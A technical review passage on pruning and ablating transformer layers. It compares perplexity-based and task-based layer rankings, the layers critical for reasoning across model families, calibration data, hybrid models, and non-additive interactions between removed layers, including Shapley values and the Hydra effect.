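Here $H_l^{(n)}$ is the entropy after layer $l$ on question $n$, and the bracket counts 1 when the inequality holds. A layer that lowers the entropy on 700 of 1,000 questions scores 0.7. The layers with the lowest scores are removed first. The score doesn't use the correct answers, so a layer that concentrates probability on a wrong answer also scores well. The score would also undervalue a layer whose output affects the answer only after later layers process it.

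Each cell in the table below gives accuracy after pruning by perplexity, then accuracy after pruning by a score based on task questions. ARC-Easy contains simpler science questions than ARC-Challenge, and PIQA tests physical common sense. WinoGrande tests whether a model can identify which of two people or things a sentence refers to, and BoolQ contains yes/no questions about a passage.

| Study and model | Layers removed | ARC-Easy | PIQA | WinoGrande | BoolQ |
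|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, LLaMA-3-8B | 7 | 60.0 / 56.2 | 73.5 / 69.4 | 55.6 / 64.8 | 48.0 / 62.7 |
| Kim and colleagues, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 7 | 64.1 / 58.8 | 75.0 / 69.0 | 55.4 / 66.6 | 62.6 / 73.7 |
| Kim and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 7 | 66.8 / 55.3 | 72.2 / 62.7 | 54.9 / 58.5 | 65.6 / 71.0 |
| Jo and colleagues, LLaMA-3-8B | 8 | 61.8 / 53.8 | 71.9 / 68.6 | 53.8 / 67.8 | 42.1 / 64.3 |

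In every row, the perplexity ranking did better on ARC-Easy and PIQA and worse on WinoGrande and BoolQ, as it did when Kim and colleagues removed nine layers. The BoolQ results deserve less weight. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, point out that pruning can bias a model towards answering "yes" or "no", which can move its BoolQ score by 20 points or more regardless of what happens on other tasks.

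One possible reason for the gap on WinoGrande is that few words in ordinary text depend on working out who or what a sentence refers to, so losing that ability raises perplexity only slightly.

Similarity between the calibration questions and the test doesn't explain the whole pattern. Jo and colleagues calibrated their score on ARC-Easy training questions, yet ARC-Easy is one of the benchmarks where their pruned model did worse than the model pruned by perplexity.

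When NVIDIA's engineers removed half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B to make a smaller model called Minitron, the best layers to remove depended on whether they measured loss or accuracy. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) compares WinoGrande accuracy after removing different runs of 16 neighbouring layers with accuracy after removing the 16 scattered layers whose removal raises the loss least. The team chose to remove a run of neighbouring layers because this preserved accuracy best.

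That choice did not preserve every ability. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) tested the released model, which NVIDIA had retrained on about 94 billion tokens with the original model as teacher. The released model kept 49% of the original's accuracy on GSM8K and 34% on MBPP+, a programming benchmark. NVIDIA had removed half the layers, so these abilities might have suffered whichever layers it chose.

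### Does reasoning need more layers than factual recall?

Gromov and colleagues argued that shallow layers are important for knowledge and deep layers for reasoning. They removed runs of similar layers from Llama-2-70B, mostly from its deeper half. Accuracy on MMLU stayed nearly level until they removed more than 40% of the layers. Accuracy fell as soon as they removed any layers on GSM8K and on HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short passage.

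They considered two explanations. Deep layers might perform more complicated computations, or they might matter whenever the model has to write many tokens before answering. To tell these apart, they had the model write out its reasoning on MMLU. Accuracy again stayed fairly level under pruning, so they favoured the first explanation, but they called the result only initial evidence.

The test is weaker than it looks, because the intact model scored about 43% on MMLU with written reasoning and about 69% without it. If the reasoning wasn't helping the model, damaging that reasoning might not lower the score much.

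Hinostroza and colleagues repeated the pruning experiment on LLaMA-3-8B and saw much the same pattern as Gromov and colleagues when they chose layers by cosine similarity. They then ranked the layers by accuracy on each task's training questions, recomputing the scores after every removal. With this ranking, HellaSwag accuracy stayed above 75% after they removed 22% of the layers, while the intact model scored 79%. GSM8K accuracy fell very little when they removed two layers.

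The early drop on HellaSwag therefore resulted largely from the layers that cosine similarity selected. The GSM8K evidence weakens the original claim less, because a model that can do without two layers may still need most of the others. The retest also used a much smaller model and removed layers one at a time instead of in a single run.

Whether HellaSwag tests reasoning is also debatable. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* treats it as a test of commonsense knowledge. In that study, removing one of the first layers of LLaMA-3.1-8B lowered HellaSwag accuracy by up to 30 points, while removing any single middle or late layer made almost no difference. HellaSwag depended mainly on early layers in this test, although it had seemed to need the deep layers when Gromov and colleagues removed many of them at once.

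Other tasks depended on different layers. Finding a stored value from its key, a simple retrieval task, relied almost entirely on the first few layers of LLaMA-3.1-8B, and removing one of them could lower the score by 80 points. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B lost more than 50 points without certain layers. The most important layers for this reasoning task were not all deep, as they included layer 6 as well as layer 23 and the final layer, 35.

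### Choosing an answer or writing one

The scoring method can change the ranking even when the questions stay the same. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers* tested this on MMLU by removing single layers from LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Two of its scoring methods use the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers, while a third has the model write its answer. With the first two, scores fell mainly when one of the earliest layers was removed. When the model had to write its answer, removing middle and deep layers also lowered scores sharply.

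The questions require the same knowledge in all three cases, so a map of "where knowledge is stored" based on answer probabilities may miss layers the model needs to express that knowledge. The paper's explanation is that writing requires multi-step reasoning and long-range consistency, which use layers throughout the model.

A simpler explanation is that small errors have more chances to spoil a written solution than a multiple-choice answer. A damaged model can answer a four-option question correctly if it still ranks the right option first, but to write a correct solution it may have to avoid a serious mistake at every step. If it had a 99% chance of getting each token right, and any error spoiled the answer, a 100-token solution would be correct only 37% of the time ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$). Generation would then be more sensitive to the loss of almost any layer, even one with no special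 role in reasoning.

Gromov and colleagues got flat results on MMLU with written reasoning, which is evidence against this explanation. But their model was much larger, and they usually fine-tuned their models after pruning to repair the damage. Comparing short and long answers to equally difficult questions would be a better test.

On MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics benchmark, removing one layer of LLaMA-3.1-8B lowered accuracy by at most 6 points. On GSM8K, where the same model had to write out its solutions, the largest drops reached about 60 points. Both benchmarks test mathematics, so some of the difference may come from the form of the answer. The questions and the model's initial accuracy also differ, which complicates the comparison. Wang and colleagues measured the loss on reference answers instead of having the model generate its own, so their mathematics ranking might not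 match one based on how many problems the model solves.

### Choosing a calibration text

Someone pruning a model for general use has to choose a calibration text without knowing every task the model will face. Hinostroza and colleagues tested several calibration texts by removing 25% of LLaMA-3-8B and averaging accuracy over eight benchmarks.

| Score and calibration data | Mean accuracy | BoolQ | MMLU |
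|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 70.0% | 82.0% | 65.1% |
| Accuracy, mixture of all eight benchmarks | 65.0% | 78.4% | 58.0% |
| Accuracy, ARC-Easy only | 63.2% | 66.9% | 44.8% |
| Cosine similarity, mixture of all eight benchmarks | 60.1% | 75.5% | 44.1% |
| Accuracy, C4 | 50.2% | 53.4% | 28.5% |

Ranking layers by accuracy gave both the best and the worst results, depending on the calibration set. Ranking by cosine similarity averaged about 60% with every set tested. C4 has no questions or answers, so accuracy on C4 presumably means how often the model predicts the next token correctly. Ranking by it would then be similar to ranking by perplexity, and its poor result fits the weak benchmark scores of other models pruned by perplexity.

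The mixture comes from the training sets of the same eight benchmarks used for testing, an advantage that a general-purpose model wouldn't have. The ARC-Easy row is a better guide to unfamiliar tasks. On the six benchmarks other than the two ARC sets, the model whose layers were ranked by accuracy on ARC-Easy averages 63.2%, compared with 61.7% for cosine similarity. Ranking by accuracy therefore gains only about 1.5 points on tasks that played no part in the ranking, compared with 4.9 points on all eight benchmarks when the ranking uses the mixture.

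The benefit is greater when the task is known in advance. Ranking the layers for each benchmark on its own training questions gave a mean of 67.5%. On BoolQ, the pruned model reached 84.0%, two points above the intact model.

Jo and colleagues also compared scores computed on task questions with scores computed on general text, and the result depended on the type of score. With eight layers removed from LLaMA-3-8B, average accuracy was 62.9% when they chose the layers using entropy scores computed on ARC-Easy questions, and 58.0% when they computed the scores on Wikipedia text. A second type of score, which measures the size but not the direction of a layer's effect on the probabilities, gave 58.9% with the questions and 59.6% with Wikipedia. They selected the best-performing statistic separately for questions and for text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the text.

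In quantization, calibration text can guide how the method rounds the weights inside each layer, as well as how it ranks the layers. Wang and colleagues gave every layer of LLaMA-3-8B the same average of 3.5 bits, so no ranking was involved. Changing the calibration text from Wikipedia alone to an equal mixture of Wikipedia and GSM8K training problems raised GSM8K accuracy from 23.3% to 39.5%. This 16-point gain is larger than the 11-point gap between the perplexity ranking and the mathematics-weighted one.

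They conclude that mixing task data with other text is better than using task data alone. Their results strongly support including some task data but only weakly support adding other text to it. With the mathematics-weighted ranking, LLaMA-3-8B averaged 68.9% with the equal mixture, 68.3% with GSM8K problems alone and 66.8% with Wikipedia alone. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 74.3% with the best mixture and 74.1% with GSM8K problems alone, a difference smaller than the variation they saw between calibration samples.

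Fine-tuning after pruning can make the choice of ranking less important. Hinostroza and colleagues fine-tuned their pruned models for each task and rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect performance scores 100. With 25% of the layers removed, models scored 60.5 when layers were ranked by accuracy and 59.6 when they were ranked by cosine similarity, and removing layers at random was competitive with both. With 50% removed, the accuracy ranking scored 42.2, cosine similarity 31.2 and random removal 20.5.

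## Are the same layers important in different model families?

Removing the first layer does great damage in almost every language model tested so far. The importance of the other layers varies between families. The last layers matter a lot in some models and little in others, and each family has different sensitive layers between the first and the last. Versions of a single model are much more alike, and the layers that a base model needs for mathematics stay critical after further training.

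### Comparing models of different depth

Layer 11 is the last layer of GPT-2 Small but sits in the middle of GPT-2-Medium, so researchers usually compare layers by relative depth. For layer $l$ of a model with $L$ layers, numbered from zero, this is

$$\frac{l}{L-1},$$

which runs from 0 for the first layer to 1 for the last. Layer 11 has a relative depth of 1 in GPT-2 Small and 0.48 in GPT-2-Medium.

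Describing a layer's position as a fraction of total depth suits a process that takes up a fixed share of the model's layers. It can mislead if the process takes a fixed number of layers, since two layers are 17% of a 12-layer model but 4% of a 48-layer one. *ADEPT* (2025), which scores layers to decide where to expand a model, reports that importance in Qwen models is concentrated in the first 10 layers, whatever the total depth.

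Comparing families also requires a common scale for the scores, because perplexity depends on how each family's tokenizer splits text. Suppose two models have the same total loss of 260 nats on a passage, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 130. Their perplexities are 13.5 and 7.4. If removing a layer adds 26 nats to both totals, perplexity rises by 4.0 points in the first model and 1.6 in the second.

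The perplexity ratios, 1.30 and 1.22, are closer but still not equal. Dividing the total loss by the number of words instead of tokens would remove the difference. Ranking the layers separately within each model also avoids the problem, but discards how large the damage is.

### The profile that many models share

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, studied 16 models with 12 to 48 layers from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families. They deleted each layer in turn and, separately, swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. Their main results for these tests cover four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, and they report similar trends in the other families.

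The altered models generally kept 72 to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. Deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic in every model. The damaged model spread its probability over many tokens instead of concentrating it on one wrong token. Swapping the last two layers was just as harmful in some models, but the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions.

The last layer is therefore less consistently important across model families than the first. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that only the first layer was crucial, and that deleting any other layer raised perplexity almost imperceptibly. When Basu and colleagues removed four layers, counting back from the end, perplexity roughly doubled in LLaMA-2-7B but rose about 10-fold in Mistral-7B and 180-fold in Qwen3.5-2B. The easiest layers to remove were in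 the middle of LLaMA-2-7B, around layer 12, but later in Mistral-7B, at layers 23 to 27 of 32.

For several models, Abbes and colleagues listed the layers whose removal did the most damage. The table shows relative depths calculated from their lists.

| Model | Number of layers | Most damaging to remove | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 0, 7, 11–13, 24 | 0, 0.20, 0.31–0.37, 0.69 |
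| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 0, 6, 8, 17, 29, 30 | 0, 0.15, 0.21, 0.44, 0.74, 0.77 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 0, 1, 6, 45–48, 63 | 0, 0.02, 0.10, 0.71–0.76, 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0, 1, 2, 7, 14, 31 | 0, 0.03, 0.06, 0.23, 0.45, 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 0, 13–19, 35, 73 | 0, 0.16–0.24, 0.44, 0.92 |

Layer 0 is on all five lists, but the last layer is on only two. All three Qwen models have a sensitive layer at a relative depth of about 0.7, and both Llama models have one near 0.2 and another near 0.45. These similarities could be characteristic of each family, although lists of six to ten layers will often share a few positions by chance. In three Mamba models, the most damaging layers were mostly at the two ends of the stack.

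Further evidence suggests that families have characteristic profiles. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) compares layer importance curves for models of different sizes. In Pythia, importance falls with depth in models from 1 to 12 billion parameters. In StarCoder, a family trained on code, the curve is erratic at every size. All the families share only one feature, which is that the first layers generally score high. *ADEPT* also found importance spread more widely across depth in Llama3-8B than in the Qwen models.

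Measuring importance differently can reverse the pattern across layers. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much skipping a layer disturbs the layers after it. In both Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest effects came from layers away from the two ends. The last layer can't score high on this measure even if the output depends heavily on it, because no layers follow it.

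### Why the first and last layers matter

Lad and colleagues propose that models process text in four overlapping stages. The earliest layers join pieces of words into whole words and names, and the next layers build features that represent meaning. Layers from about the midpoint turn these features into candidate next tokens, and the last few layers rule out unlikely candidates.

As evidence for the first stage, they show that attention heads in early layers attend mostly to nearby tokens. One head in layer 2 of Pythia-2.8B carries information from the earlier pieces of a long word to its last piece. But if missing context were the main reason early layers are critical, removing only their attention should cause most of the damage that removing the whole layer does.

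Two experiments point to the feed-forward sublayer instead. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) removed attention and feed-forward sublayers separately from Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Removing one of the first feed-forward sublayers made the models fail completely, while removing attention there did less harm. When Basu and colleagues heavily compressed a single feed-forward matrix in layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, perplexity rose from 23 to about 460,000.

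These results fit better with another suggestion from Lad and colleagues, that the first layer extends the embedding by converting each token's vector into the form that later layers use. A feed-forward sublayer could do much of this conversion, since it processes each token separately.

Early layers may also be critical because they help create a few very large activations that later layers rely on. Jamshidi and Shvets (2026), in *PALS*, cite earlier work in which zeroing such outliers sharply reduced accuracy. Nepal and colleagues connect the failures in early layers to "super weights", a tiny set of weights that a model needs to write fluently. This shows that the outliers matter, but not that losing them explains the damage from removing a layer. A direct test would remove an early layer, restore the large activations, and measure how much of the model's performance returns.

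In ShortGPT's sublayer test on LLaMA-2-7B, nearly all the damage from removing the last layer came from losing its feed-forward sublayer. Lad and colleagues provide a possible reason. They multiplied each feed-forward neuron's output weights by the matrix that produces the logits, to see which tokens the neuron directly makes more or less likely. Neurons that promote particular tokens were most common about 85% of the way through the model. Neurons that suppress particular tokens became more common near the end, where the feed-forward updates also grew larger.

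They then ran blocks of five layers twice. Repeating blocks in the second half of a model consistently made its predictions more confident, as expected if these layers narrow down the candidates. The experiment tests what late layers can do, but it doesn't show that losing this function is why removing the last layer does so much harm.

### Why late layers are often cheap to remove

This is partly because the residual stream grows with depth, so a late layer's update changes it relatively little. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) proposes another cause, involving attention heads that have little to contribute.

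A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so the head has to attend to something even when no earlier token is useful. Many heads put most of their weight on the first token, a special marker that starts every text. Sok and colleagues score each head by its average weight on that marker. For a text of $T$ tokens,

$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\alpha_{t,0},$$

where $\alpha_{t,0}$ is the weight that token $t$ gives to the marker. If four tokens give it weights of 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the head scores 0.9.

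Such a head adds nearly the same vector to every text. In a decoder-only model, the marker has no earlier tokens to attend to, so its hidden state is the same whatever text follows. A head with 90% of its attention weight on the marker therefore gets 90% of its weighted sum from a fixed vector.

Sok and colleagues zeroed one head at a time in Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Removing high-scoring heads, which were concentrated in late layers, barely changed MMLU accuracy, while removing low-scoring heads sometimes lowered it. This is direct evidence that the models can do without these heads one at a time, although few of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads would matter much on their own.

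The evidence that these heads make whole layers removable is weaker. A layer can be removed only if its feed-forward sublayer is also dispensable, which the score doesn't measure. Sok and colleagues used each layer's average score to choose layers for removal, and in three of four models this worked better than removing late layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing late layers worked better, with an average accuracy of 42.6% compared with 39.0%. Some early layers of that model also have high scores, yet removing their heads sometimes lowered accuracy.

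They also haven't tested the proposed mechanism. Some attention designs let a head's weights add up to less than 1, so the head doesn't need the marker. If removing late layers from a model with such a design still did little harm to its performance, the marker would not be the cause.

### How much of layer 0 can a model lose?

Basu and colleagues measured how critical layer 0 is in six models by pruning a growing share of its weights while leaving the other layers intact. They recorded the highest share at which perplexity rose by less than 100 points. The last column, calculated from each model's original perplexity, shows how much worse the model could get before it counted as failing.

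| Model | Width | Highest share pruned without failure | Rise in perplexity allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 50% | 4.8-fold |
| GPT-2 Medium | 1,024 | 50% | 6.0-fold |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2,048 | 60% | 8.4-fold |
| LFM2-2.6B | 2,560 | 80% | 3.9-fold |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 80% | 10.6-fold |
| Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 95% | 16.8-fold |

These are the highest shares the models tolerated, so failure begins somewhere above them. For example, GPT-2 Small tolerated 50% and failed at 70%.

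Wider models (those with longer hidden states) generally tolerated more pruning. Width doesn't fully explain this, because Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B are equally wide but tolerated different amounts. Some of that gap may come from the test, which uses a fixed rise in raw perplexity and so allows Mistral-7B a larger proportional rise. LFM2-2.6B, a hybrid of attention and convolution, matched Qwen3-8B even though the test set the strictest limit for it.

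A model can tolerate heavy pruning of layer 0 and still collapse when every layer is pruned. Qwen3-8B and LFM2-2.6B both tolerated losing 80% of layer 0's weights, but pruning half the weights in every layer multiplied perplexity by 42,922 in Qwen3-8B and by only 7 in LFM2-2.6B. The collapse in Qwen3-8B must therefore come from damage to other layers or from the combined effect of pruning them all.

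Families also differ in which matrices are sensitive. Basu and colleagues report that the value projection, which determines what information an attention head passes on, was the least sensitive kind of matrix in GPT-2 but the second most sensitive in LLaMA-2. They conclude that a fixed rule about which matrices to compress doesn't transfer from one family to another.

The method of pruning may explain part of this reversal. The GPT-2 ranking comes from a crude rule and very heavy compression. When Basu and colleagues pruned half the weights with Wanda, a method that takes activations into account, the least sensitive matrix in GPT-2 Small was the query projection. In LLaMA-2-7B, pruning one kind of matrix with Wanda raised perplexity by only 0.04 to 0.28 points, so even pruning a high-ranked matrix did little damage.

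### Does protecting important layers help every family?

If some families depend on their layers more unevenly than others, pruning the important layers less should help those families most. Jamshidi and Shvets tested such a rule, PALS, which scores each layer by the 99th percentile of its activation magnitudes, so layers with large outliers score high. PALS prunes as little as 45% of the weights in high-scoring layers and as much as 55% in low-scoring ones, with an overall target of 50%.

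(The printed formula has a plus sign where it needs a minus, and would prune the high-scoring layers more. The reported allocations follow the written description, so this is probably a misprint.)

| Model | Intact perplexity | 50% pruned from every layer | PALS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.33 | 12.92 | 10.96 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 5.46 | 10.48 | 10.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.74 | 6.31 | 6.31 |

PALS helped LLaMA-2-7B, barely helped LLaMA-3-8B and didn't help Mistral-7B. Jamshidi and Shvets suggest that LLaMA-3 distributes its computation more evenly because it was trained on more data, and that Mistral does so because its attention design is different.

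Even the gain on LLaMA-2-7B may come from PALS making up for a problem in the baseline. Basu and colleagues also pruned half the weights from every layer of this model with Wanda, the method that PALS builds on, and got a perplexity of 6.94, which is far better than either pruned result in the table.

The benchmark results for LLaMA-2-7B also look odd. PALS kept 93.3 or 93.4% of the intact model's accuracy on each of four very different benchmarks, and uniform pruning kept 91.7 or 91.8% on each. Real scores rarely fall by such equal proportions, so these results add little support.

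PALS pruned the middle layers most in all three models, but this doesn't show that the three families share a profile either. Jamshidi and Shvets acknowledge that their rescaling and limits partly impose this pattern. Any model with larger outliers near its ends would get a similar allocation.

### Hybrid models

In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) tested whether hybrid models have the same profile, using two small models. Qwen3.5-0.8B has 18 layers with linear attention, which keeps a running summary of the text, and 6 with ordinary attention. Falcon-H1-0.5B has 36 layers, each of which runs attention and a Mamba-2 path side by side.

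In Qwen3.5-0.8B, removing layer 15, an ordinary attention layer, lowered accuracy most on MMLU and ARC-Challenge. Removing layer 0 had the second-largest effect on accuracy but a much larger effect on perplexity. Borobia and colleagues ran five trials, removing six random layers in each. Perplexity reached 204,370 in the one trial that removed layer 0 and averaged about 350 in the others.

They also report that removing six random layers did 119 times as much proportional damage to Qwen2.5-0.5B, an ordinary transformer, as to the hybrid. But a single trial that removes layer 0 can dominate an average over five trials, so the difference may partly reflect which layers were removed.

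For Falcon, they removed one of the two paths from a third of the layers at a time. The table gives accuracy on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, and on GSM8K mathematics problems.

| Layers affected | MMLU without Mamba-2 | MMLU without attention | GSM8K without Mamba-2 | GSM8K without attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8% | 56.8% | 40% | 40% |
| First third | 25.5% | 27.8% | 2% | 4% |
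| Middle third | 45.4% | 44.1% | 28% | 0% |
| Last third | 53.8% | 55.3% | 16% | 26% |

On MMLU, the profile matches that of many transformers, in which early layers are critical and removing late ones does little harm. On mathematics, however, the model solved none of the 50 test problems without attention in its middle layers, and it also solved many fewer when either path was removed from the last third. With so few problems, the exact order of the middle and late results for Mamba-2 is uncertain.

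Borobia and colleagues also tested whether the relative size of a layer's update predicts how much accuracy falls when the layer or path is removed. The correlation was 0.547 in Qwen3.5-0.8B and 0.265 in Falcon. In the Qwen model, layer 0 has by far the largest relative update and the second-largest effect on accuracy, so it may account for much of the correlation.

The reported p-value of 0.025 for the Falcon result treats 72 measurements as independent, but each layer's update appears twice, once for each path. With 36 independent points, the p-value would be about 0.12.

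### Critical layers after further training

Nepal and colleagues asked whether training a finished model further changes which layers it needs for mathematics. They tested four versions each of Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B:

- the base model, trained only to predict text
- a version trained to follow instructions
- a version trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers
- a distilled version, trained on the written solutions of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1

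They skipped one layer at a time and had the model write solutions to 1,000 GSM8K problems and 500 harder ones from MATH500.

The same layers stood out in all four versions of each model. In Qwen, removing layer 23 did more damage than removing any other layer except those at the very start, while layers 15 and 18 stood out in Llama. Removing a critical layer typically lowered accuracy by 60 to 80%. The pattern was similar for easy and hard problems and across areas of mathematics.

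The critical layers are at different relative depths in the two families. Qwen's layer 23, out of 28 layers, is at about 0.85, while Llama's layers 15 and 18 are at about 0.48 and 0.58. Both sublayers contributed to the damage at Qwen's layer 23 and Llama's layer 15, but nearly all of the damage at Llama's layer 18 came from the feed-forward sublayer.

Models without a critical layer could still write fluently. In one example, Qwen without layer 23 correctly chose to divide 120 pages by 0.4 pages per minute to find a reading time, but gave the answer as 2,400 minutes instead of 300. Llama without layer 15 set up the same problem correctly but got 20/8 wrong. The critical layers may therefore be needed more for arithmetic than for planning a solution, although two examples are very little evidence.

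On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, no layer stood out in the same way, and the largest drops were only 10 to 30%. Nepal and colleagues conclude that mathematical reasoning needs specialized layers and recall does not. But trivia answers are usually much shorter than worked solutions, which may explain part of the difference. The scoring was also lenient, counting an answer as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in it.

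To investigate the contrast, they grouped the hidden states of a text's tokens at each layer. On mathematics, the groups differed most from those at layer 0 in layers 20 to 25 of Qwen and 13 to 18 of Llama, which include the critical layers. On trivia, the groups changed little. They suggest that the critical layers relate different kinds of tokens, such as numbers and operators, but they call the analysis exploratory because it used only one long prompt for each task.

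This stability may not hold for other measures of importance. When Wang and colleagues ranked Qwen2.5-7B's layers by how much rounding their weights reduced math performance, layer 23 was not among the top seven. The two experiments don't contradict each other, because they altered the layers in different ways and measured different effects. The layers Nepal and colleagues found critical are therefore important to keep in the model, but not necessarily to keep at high precision.

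The similarity between base and instruction-tuned versions of a model is easier to explain than the similarity between different sizes of Pythia or Qwen. An instruction-tuned model starts with the base model's weights, and further training usually changes them only slightly. Models of different sizes in a family usually share a design and training data but start from separate random weights. Two families may differ in design, training data and starting weights, and researchers haven't isolated which of these differences changes which layers are critical.

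Removing a layer can do different amounts of damage even in models derived from the same base model. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* reports that distillation spreads reasoning ability more evenly across layers and makes models more robust to losing one. This is compatible with the results of Nepal and colleagues, because the same layer can remain the most damaging to remove even when the damage is smaller. Someone who has ranked a base model's layers could reasonably reuse the top of that ranking for its fine-tuned versions, but would need to measure again to know how much accuracy is lost by removing each layer.

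## Do single-layer scores predict the loss of several layers?

Single-layer scores give only a rough prediction of the damage from removing several layers. Removing layers together usually does more damage than the sum of their separate scores, but sometimes it does less. A ranking can still be useful for pruning, especially if the experimenter recomputes it after each removal.

### When the damages don't add up

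Let $\Delta(S)$ be the rise in loss when an experimenter removes a set of layers $S$. The interaction between layers A and B is

$$I(A,B) = \Delta(\{A,B\}) - \Delta(\{A\}) - \Delta(\{B\}).$$

The interaction between layers A and B is the damage from removing both, minus the sum of the damage from removing each alone. If it is zero, the damage is additive. Suppose the damage is 0.1 from removing A alone, 0.1 from removing B alone, and 3.0 from removing both, so the interaction is 2.8. This could happen if A and B do the same job and either one is enough. A single-layer sweep would make both look redundant, but deleting both would do 15 times the damage that the scores predict.

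The loss increases from removing individual layers can also fail to add up when neither layer affects the other, because loss is not a linear function of the logits. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens, and layers A and B each add 3 to the correct token's logit lead. With both layers, the lead is 6 and the loss is 0.002 nats. Removing either layer raises the loss to 0.049, and removing both raises it to 0.693. The joint increase is about 7.5 times the sum of the separate increases.

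The interaction can be negative for essential layers. If removing either of two layers already ruins the predictions, removing the other as well adds little to the loss.

Su and colleagues divided the layers of several models into groups and measured the loss for every combination of removed groups. They compared the damage from removing groups together with the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. On Qwen3-1.7B, the average gap between the two was 21% of the average damage with two groups removed and 50% with six. On a Llama model, it rose from 7% to 25%. Excluding the groups essential to the model, the average interaction between two groups was positive. It was strongest for neighbouring groups and close to zero for groups more than about 10 layers apart.

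This complicates pruning because neighbouring layers tend to have similar scores, so the lowest-ranked layers are often adjacent. *When Does Blockwise Additivity Break?* (2026) reports that single-layer scores select a nearly contiguous set of layers that is far from the best set.

In Garcia's experiments, removing one random layer raised perplexity by 5.2% on average. If each further layer had the same effect on the loss, removing five would raise perplexity by about 29%, but the measured rise was 99%. Removing one layer chosen by the swapping test raised perplexity by 5.6%, no better than removing a random one, but removing five chosen this way raised it by only 52%.

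### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members. For layers, we remove all of them one by one in a random order and record how much each removal adds to the damage. A layer's Shapley value is its average increase over all possible orders. In the example above, removing A adds 0.1 if it goes first and 2.9 if it goes second, so its value is 1.5. B's value is also 1.5, and the two add up to the full damage of 3.0.

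For a set $N$ of $n$ layers, the value of layer $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[\Delta(S \cup \{i\}) - \Delta(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the layers in $S$ go before layer $i$.

A layer can have a high Shapley value even if removing it from the intact model does little damage. Layer A has a value of 1.5, but the damage from removing it alone is only 0.1. The formula also gives the same total weight to every number of layers already removed, from none to $n-1$. If a 32-layer model collapses after losing ten layers, about two thirds of the weight in the average goes to models that had already collapsed.

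An exact calculation for 32 layers would need about 4.3 billion altered models. Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024), in *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, estimated the values for Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B, scoring each sublayer separately. They removed only runs of up to four neighbouring sublayers. For a model with 64 sublayers, this takes about 250 altered models.

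The top three sublayers accounted for 29% of the total in Llama3-8B and about 37% in each of the other two models, whereas equal shares would have given them 2 to 5%. In every model, they were the attention and feed-forward sublayers of layer 0 and the feed-forward sublayer of another early layer. Ordinary ablation gave similar results. In Llama3-8B, removing one of the top three lowered performance by 29% on average, compared with 1.6% for any other sublayer.

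The agreement is partly due to the sampling. Distant layers that can replace each other are never removed together in these runs, so the estimate misses many of the cases where a Shapley value would differ from a single-layer score. The results are good evidence that a few early sublayers matter a great deal, but they only weakly support the conclusion that the others matter little.

### Later layers can make up for a missing one

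McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied how later layers respond to an ablation. They used a 7-billion-parameter model of the same design as DeepMind's Chinchilla and 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. For each sublayer, they measured two effects on the logit of the model's preferred answer:

- The direct effect is the change in the logit if every later layer's output stays as it was in the intact model.
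- The total effect also includes the changes in later layers, and is what ordinary ablation measures.

For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers. In one example, ablating the attention sublayer of layer 18 made the attention sublayer of layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Late feed-forward sublayers, which often lower the logit of the preferred answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit, so ablating a sublayer that directly added 2.0 to the logit would lower it by only about 0.6.

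Early layers showed the opposite pattern, with large total effects but almost no direct effect, because they act on the answer through later layers. Single-layer ablation can therefore make middle layers look less important relative to early ones than their direct effects suggest.

Adding up single-head scores can underestimate the effect of removing several attention heads together, because some heads back up others. When GPT-2 Small completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", three heads normally supply the right name, and eight backup heads can take over. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that removing the three main heads changed the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28. Removing all eleven changed it by 1.30, nearly twice the 0.67 expected from adding up the single-head effects. The effects of removing a random set of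 the same size were roughly additive.

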